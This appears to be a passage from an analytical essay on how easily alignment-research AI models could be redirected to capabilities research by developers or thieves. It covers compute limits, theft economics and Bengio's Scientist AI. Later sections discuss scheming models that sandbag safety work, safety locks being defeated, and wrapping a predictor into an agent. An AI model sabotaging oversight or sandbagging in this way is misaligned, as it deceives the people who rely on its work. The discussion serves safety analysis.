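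The estimated cost of running the agents could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a thief or open-weight user pays for chips instead of a developer's prices, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It could be too low because the $22 covers only experiments on small models. If each agent also used 100 chips continuously, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the team's annual cost would rise from $19 million to about $194 million, which is about the cost of training the model.

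### What redirection does not supply

Someone who steals a research model gets much less than a research organisation has. RAND lists only two requirements for running stolen weights: enough computing power, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief would need more than these two things to improve on the model.

A thief may lack the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, so nobody can steal them all in one file. But some are easier to leak than weights, because an employee can pass them on in a short conversation. The paper recommends limiting how much of this knowledge any one person or system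 holds. The same advice applies to research agents, since a model trained on a company's internal code and notes might reveal some of its methods to a thief.

Agents can supply some of the training data themselves, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Chen and colleagues' study. The thief would still lack any human feedback the developer had collected and its records of how customers use its products.

Agents are less able to replace experienced staff. OpenAI's staff still had to step in during many of their agents' longer tasks. A thief without such staff would complete fewer tasks and might not notice when an agent had gone wrong. Large training runs also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together.

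The chips are concentrated in a few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. Another study it cites found cloud data centres with graphics chips, the kind used for most AI work, in only 30 countries. Customers elsewhere can rent chips from abroad, but the provider can ask who they are and may notice what they are doing.

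Smuggling is another source of chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to run thousands of small post-training experiments at once but far fewer than developers use to pretrain a leading model.

### How far computing power limits research

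If more research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, a redirected model could help even a poorly equipped actor catch up. If it can't, the agents will produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Economists often describe such a relationship with this formula:

pace of research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a value of 1 for labour, computing power or pace means the developer's current level. The number ρ (rho) expresses how well labour and computing power can replace each other, with higher values meaning that they do so more easily. The table gives three illustrative values for an actor with ten times the developer's research labour:

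| How well labour replaces chips | ρ | Pace with the same chips | Pace with 1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | −1 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| Moderately | −0.2 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| Well | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The answer changes the pace by a factor of less than three with the developer's own chips, and by a factor of about 160 with 1% of the chips. The last column overstates the actor's pace, because running the agents would also take chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

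In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this relationship from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing along with AI models, the two became complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies and a period when people did almost all the research, so they cannot settle which version of the model is right.

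The companies' behaviour suggests that chips are scarce even for them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than for the final training of released models. OpenAI's researchers also quickly found other uses for most of the chips taken from Astra-class models. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic only about doubled despite its many agents. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could the agents' mistakes or the time they spent waiting for people.

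Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that computing power may be less of a constraint than it seems. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. They can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it sped up a small training program.

The studies of AARs give some support to both sides. Chen and colleagues' agents used short training runs to find methods that also worked on somewhat larger models, whereas the method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. Small experiments can evidently produce good ideas, but finding out which ones work at the frontier may take a large experiment.

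A shortage of computing power would probably limit redirected research most in pretraining, where some problems appear only at large scale. An actor with a few hundred chips could still use a redirected model to improve the post-training of existing open-weight models or make them cheaper to run. This would be capabilities research, but it would be unlikely to produce a new frontier model.

A state is in a stronger position than other thieves, because it may have both the means to steal a well-guarded model and the chips to use it. China's share of cluster performance is about a fifth of America's. According to the formula, a thief with a fifth of the developer's chips and the same research labour would work at between 33% and 54% of the developer's pace across the three values of ρ. National totals are only a rough guide to what one project could use, but a state with that much computing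 power could benefit from a stolen model even if labour were a poor substitute for chips.

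## Whether easy redirection defeats the case for alignment-research AIs

A developer can redirect its own alignment-research AI with a new briefing, and a thief who already has the weights may need only a few hundred dollars. That could make it seem pointless to restrict such a model, or even reckless to build one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that can do useful alignment research has most of the skill that capabilities research needs.
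2. Removing the limits on its use costs far less than building the model did.
3. Someone with access to the model will want to remove them.
4. Restricting the model to alignment work therefore gives little protection.

Several writers have defended parts of this argument, usually while discussing something else. Even if the whole argument is right, it shows that nobody should build the model only if the case for building it depends on the restriction, and some supporters make a case that doesn't.

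### Is the skill really the same?

Leike and Cotton-Barratt both think that experimental alignment research takes much the same skill as capabilities research. Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *AI for AI safety*. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. He warns that systems in this range could probably also drive rapid progress in capabilities "if applied to the task", which would make them worth redirecting.

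Conceptual alignment research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, might need a different skill. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that this research might be easier to automate in one respect, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. A model that could do only this work would be hard to redirect.

Carlsmith's plan, however, starts with AI systems doing a huge amount of experimental alignment research, partly to find out how far people can trust AI on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that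 building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts will not require major conceptual advances. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) do experimental research, like the models his plan needs first.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, and can recover from a failure and try again, whereas alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. If the commenter is right, a model will usually become useful for capabilities research before it becomes useful for alignment.

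### Locks and missing skills

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare an AI system trained with rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is strong enough, it can take the fish. Safety mechanisms are the bear's cage, and Bengio and colleagues say there is evidence that every conventional lock tried so far can be defeated. They mainly worry about the system breaking out, but people who hold the weights can defeat the safety mechanisms even more easily.

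Good evidence shows that limits imposed by instructions, filters and refusals are cheap to remove. This is less certain for limits that come from missing skills, because someone has to teach the model those skills. Even expensive retraining, though, could cost far less than building a frontier model.

### Who would want to remove the limits

Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous AI. Some would underestimate the risk, some would accept it for profit or to do harm, and a few might welcome machines replacing humanity. Redirecting an alignment-research AI doesn't require such an extreme motive, because ordinary competition gives a developer a reason to do it, and a user of an open-weight model might only want a better research assistant.

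A developer could respond by giving very few people access. Suppose that each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of redirecting or leaking the model in a given year:

chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Here n is the number of people with access. With 20 people the chance is about 2%, and with 2,000 it is about 86%. People influence one another, so their choices are not independent, but the number of people still matters a great deal.

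Limiting access to a small group is a good way to keep outsiders from redirecting the model to capabilities research, but it doesn't stop the developer from doing so if the group includes the managers who decide what the model works on. It also gives those managers more control, because fewer colleagues can see what they are doing, and it shuts out most of the alignment researchers who could use the model.

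### How much redirection adds

Leike answered his own warning by saying that machine learning research would become automated anyway. If general models can already do this research as well as the alignment-research AI, the restriction still gives little protection, but redirecting the AI would add little to what those models can already do.

This describes the AARs well, since they run on general Claude models. Reassigning an AAR to capabilities work would give Anthropic another copy of a model it already has, and the agent's alignment research would stop.

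Carlsmith gives a broader version of this reply when he considers whether using AI for safety would speed up capabilities. He argues that safety projects can concentrate on using a large share of AI research skills for safety once those skills exist, rather than on making them arrive sooner. He also thinks it is often worth speeding up applications that are especially useful for safety, particularly where they overlap little with capabilities research. Because companies already spend so much on capabilities, he expects the extra speedup from safety work to be small and easy to outweigh.

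The reply is convincing for a model of ordinary ability, but less so for one that is ahead of its rivals. A safety team's budget may be a tiny share of all spending on AI and still produce the best research model in existence. The extra risk depends on that model's lead:

added capabilities research = chance of redirection × (output of the redirected model − output of the best alternative)

If the restricted model is far ahead, even a small chance of redirection could matter.

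In that situation, delaying redirection by a few months could be worthwhile. If a safeguard or good security held for three months while 100 agents worked on alignment, they would complete 25 agent-years of research before anyone else could use the model. Carlsmith thinks extra time would be extremely valuable if AI were rapidly improving AI, since rushing alignment research then would be very dangerous. But the delay helps only if the developer spends it on alignment and applies the results to its next model. A developer that used the three months to advance its other models could finish with a wider gap between their capabilities and what anyone knows how to make safe.

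Easy redirection doesn't refute Carlsmith's case, because he argues for putting a great deal of AI labour into safety whether or not the same models could do other work. Among other practical failures, he worries that developers will invest too little in safety work and that the idea will give them cover for building dangerous models. He replies that its use as cover wouldn't make the idea itself wrong. When redirection is easy, both failures are more likely, because a company can win support for a research model by promising alignment work and then switch it to capabilities research.

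### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

In 2026, there was debate over whether safety researchers should go further and deliberately improve the skills that alignment research lacks. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued for making AI systems able to fully automate safety work earlier, relative to when they reach more dangerous abilities. Such systems would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and untidy conceptual problems. Handing work over to less capable systems should be safer, so they want the necessary skills to arrive while general ability is still fairly low. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

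Wei Dai suggested improving AI systems' strategic competence, their ability to judge large decisions about the future. A competent system might realise that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warned that a misaligned system could use the same competence to take power. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a project to measure and improve how well language models reason about questions with no answer key, such as philosophical ones.

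The main objection is that capabilities research also needs judgement on questions with no answer key, so better judgement would speed it up too. Improvements in reasoning have spread before. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped inspire the training methods behind modern reasoning models. Faster capabilities progress would also leave less time for work that is hard to hurry, such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their chips.

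The worrying part of redirection is that others could copy the method used to improve an alignment-research AI, even if the AI itself were perfectly secure. If a safety team published a way to make models better at philosophy, a capabilities team could apply it to its own model and test the result on research decisions.

Supporters can answer that companies are already working on every important skill, so a small safety project will hardly change the pace of capabilities research. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have neglected conceptual reasoning and that a small project could improve it quickly. If the skill is easy to improve and broadly useful, improving it will probably help capabilities research too. The two claims are compatible only if the skill is narrow. The most useful evidence would be a training method that clearly improved philosophical reasoning but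 left performance on research tasks almost unchanged.

Skill may also be the wrong thing to speed up. People would have to trust an AI system before letting it take over alignment research, and current models can be dishonest or too eager to please. General progress may supply the skill by default, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee trustworthiness. It therefore seems better for a safety team to work on trustworthiness, unless it has found an unusually narrow skill to improve.

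### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

Redirection by a person is a form of misuse, in which someone directs a model towards a harmful end and the model complies. Misaligned behaviour is a different problem, in which the model acts against what its users or developer want, so we can infer little about misalignment from how easy redirection is. A model that follows instructions faithfully can even be more useful to someone who steals it.

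A restriction that anyone with the weights, including a thief, could remove may still make a model less likely to act against its users. Carlsmith is especially concerned about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims while seeking power. He thinks this requires a system that plans ahead, understands its own situation and has long-term goals. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but each AI system could work on short, limited tasks without knowing much about the wider world, and some of the work might not need an agent at all. A developer could use these limits to reduce the risk of scheming.

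Alignment research is a poor fit for such a limited model, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the plan, points out that an AI system working on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how safeguards fail. Carlsmith agrees that such work is more dangerous than research in a narrower science, other things being equal. He thinks the added risk is worth taking, since frontier models already learn about these subjects from the internet.

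The two kinds of problem can also make each other worse. Carlsmith worries that a power-seeking system would sabotage safety research more than other work, because successful safety research would threaten its plans. If so, a scheming alignment-research AI might do mediocre work on its official assignment and much better work after someone redirected it to capabilities research. Someone who stole the model would probably also discard the developer's monitoring, and so would be less likely to notice if the model turned against them.

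### An AI scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid misaligned behaviour by building a system that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system's answers are probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that putting greater ability into explanation instead of action should leave less opportunity for deception and power-seeking.

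The proposal has several measures to keep the system from developing goals. Its training objective does not depend on what happens when it interacts with the world, so it gets no reward for influencing events. Users can also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, so that an election forecast, for example, could not be a way of swaying the result. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the idea from a team led by Bengio. The safety case addresses systems that become goal-directed without their designers intending it.

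Deliberate conversion is another matter. One planned use of the Scientist AI is to check the actions that an ordinary AI agent proposes:

allow an action if P(harm, given the action) is below a chosen limit

A person who wanted an agent could put a different question to the same predictor:

chosen action = the action with the highest P(goal achieved, given the action)

A simple program could list possible actions, get the predictor's probability that each would achieve the user's goal, carry out the best one, report the result and repeat. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's. LawZero counts affordances (the things a system is able to do) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency, and the program supplies both without changing any weights. The resulting agent might be slow and clumsy, especially at long tasks where it has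 to think of good actions before it can compare them, but nobody can measure this until a capable Scientist AI exists.

A user might not even need to convert Scientist AI to use it for capabilities research. Bengio and colleagues list three main uses for it: speeding up science in general, acting as a guardrail, and helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. They also say it could design experiments. Helping to build more able AI is capabilities research, even when the aim is to build it safely, so the proposal limits how the system behaves but leaves it free to work on almost any subject. A capabilities team could ask it which of ten training methods was most likely to work, then run the experiment themselves.

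To address misuse, Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would affect the world in unethical ways, and that guardrails could restrain agents that other people build. Both measures depend on the operator using them, so they would work on a served model but not if someone stole the model and ran it themselves.

They also suggest using a general non-agentic system to create training data for a narrow specialist with no knowledge of hacking or persuasion. They think such a specialist could not escape human control by itself, but warn that a narrow agent might find a way to make more capable versions of itself. An alignment specialist would be unusually well placed to do this because its job is to train models.

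If the Scientist AI works as intended, it would greatly reduce the risk of a research model turning against its users, which is a good reason to develop it. But it would do little to stop its users from redirecting it, so it would need the same security as any other research model of equal ability.

### One model, kept secret or released

Suppose a laboratory builds an alignment-research AI that is as good at research as the best closed general models will be in six months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, so the new model would be about ten months ahead of any model people can download.

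If the laboratory keeps it secret, few people can redirect it. For the developer, redirection is free and could bring its capabilities research forward by up to six months, provided it has no general model of equal ability. Only its own policy prevents this. If an outsider who relies on open-weight models has a 5% chance of stealing the model, the expected gain is:

5% × 10 months = half a month

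A 5% chance of theft may still be too high if the thief is a state with plenty of chips. But better security can reduce that chance, and the laboratory gets the alignment research in the meantime. In this case, easy redirection is a reason to guard the model and let outsiders check what it works on, but a weak reason not to build the model, unless nobody can trust the developer.

If the developer releases the weights, everyone who relied on open-weight models gains the full ten months, 20 times the thief's expected gain, and rival developers gain up to six. With so many users, some will certainly redirect the model. Training it to refuse capabilities research would delay them by perhaps a few days, so the developer should decide on the release as if the model had no restriction.

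The release would benefit alignment researchers outside the laboratory, who would gain the same ten months, but they are far fewer than the people working on capabilities and have fewer chips. The laboratory could instead wait about ten months for open-weight models to catch up and meanwhile let outside alignment researchers use the model on its servers.
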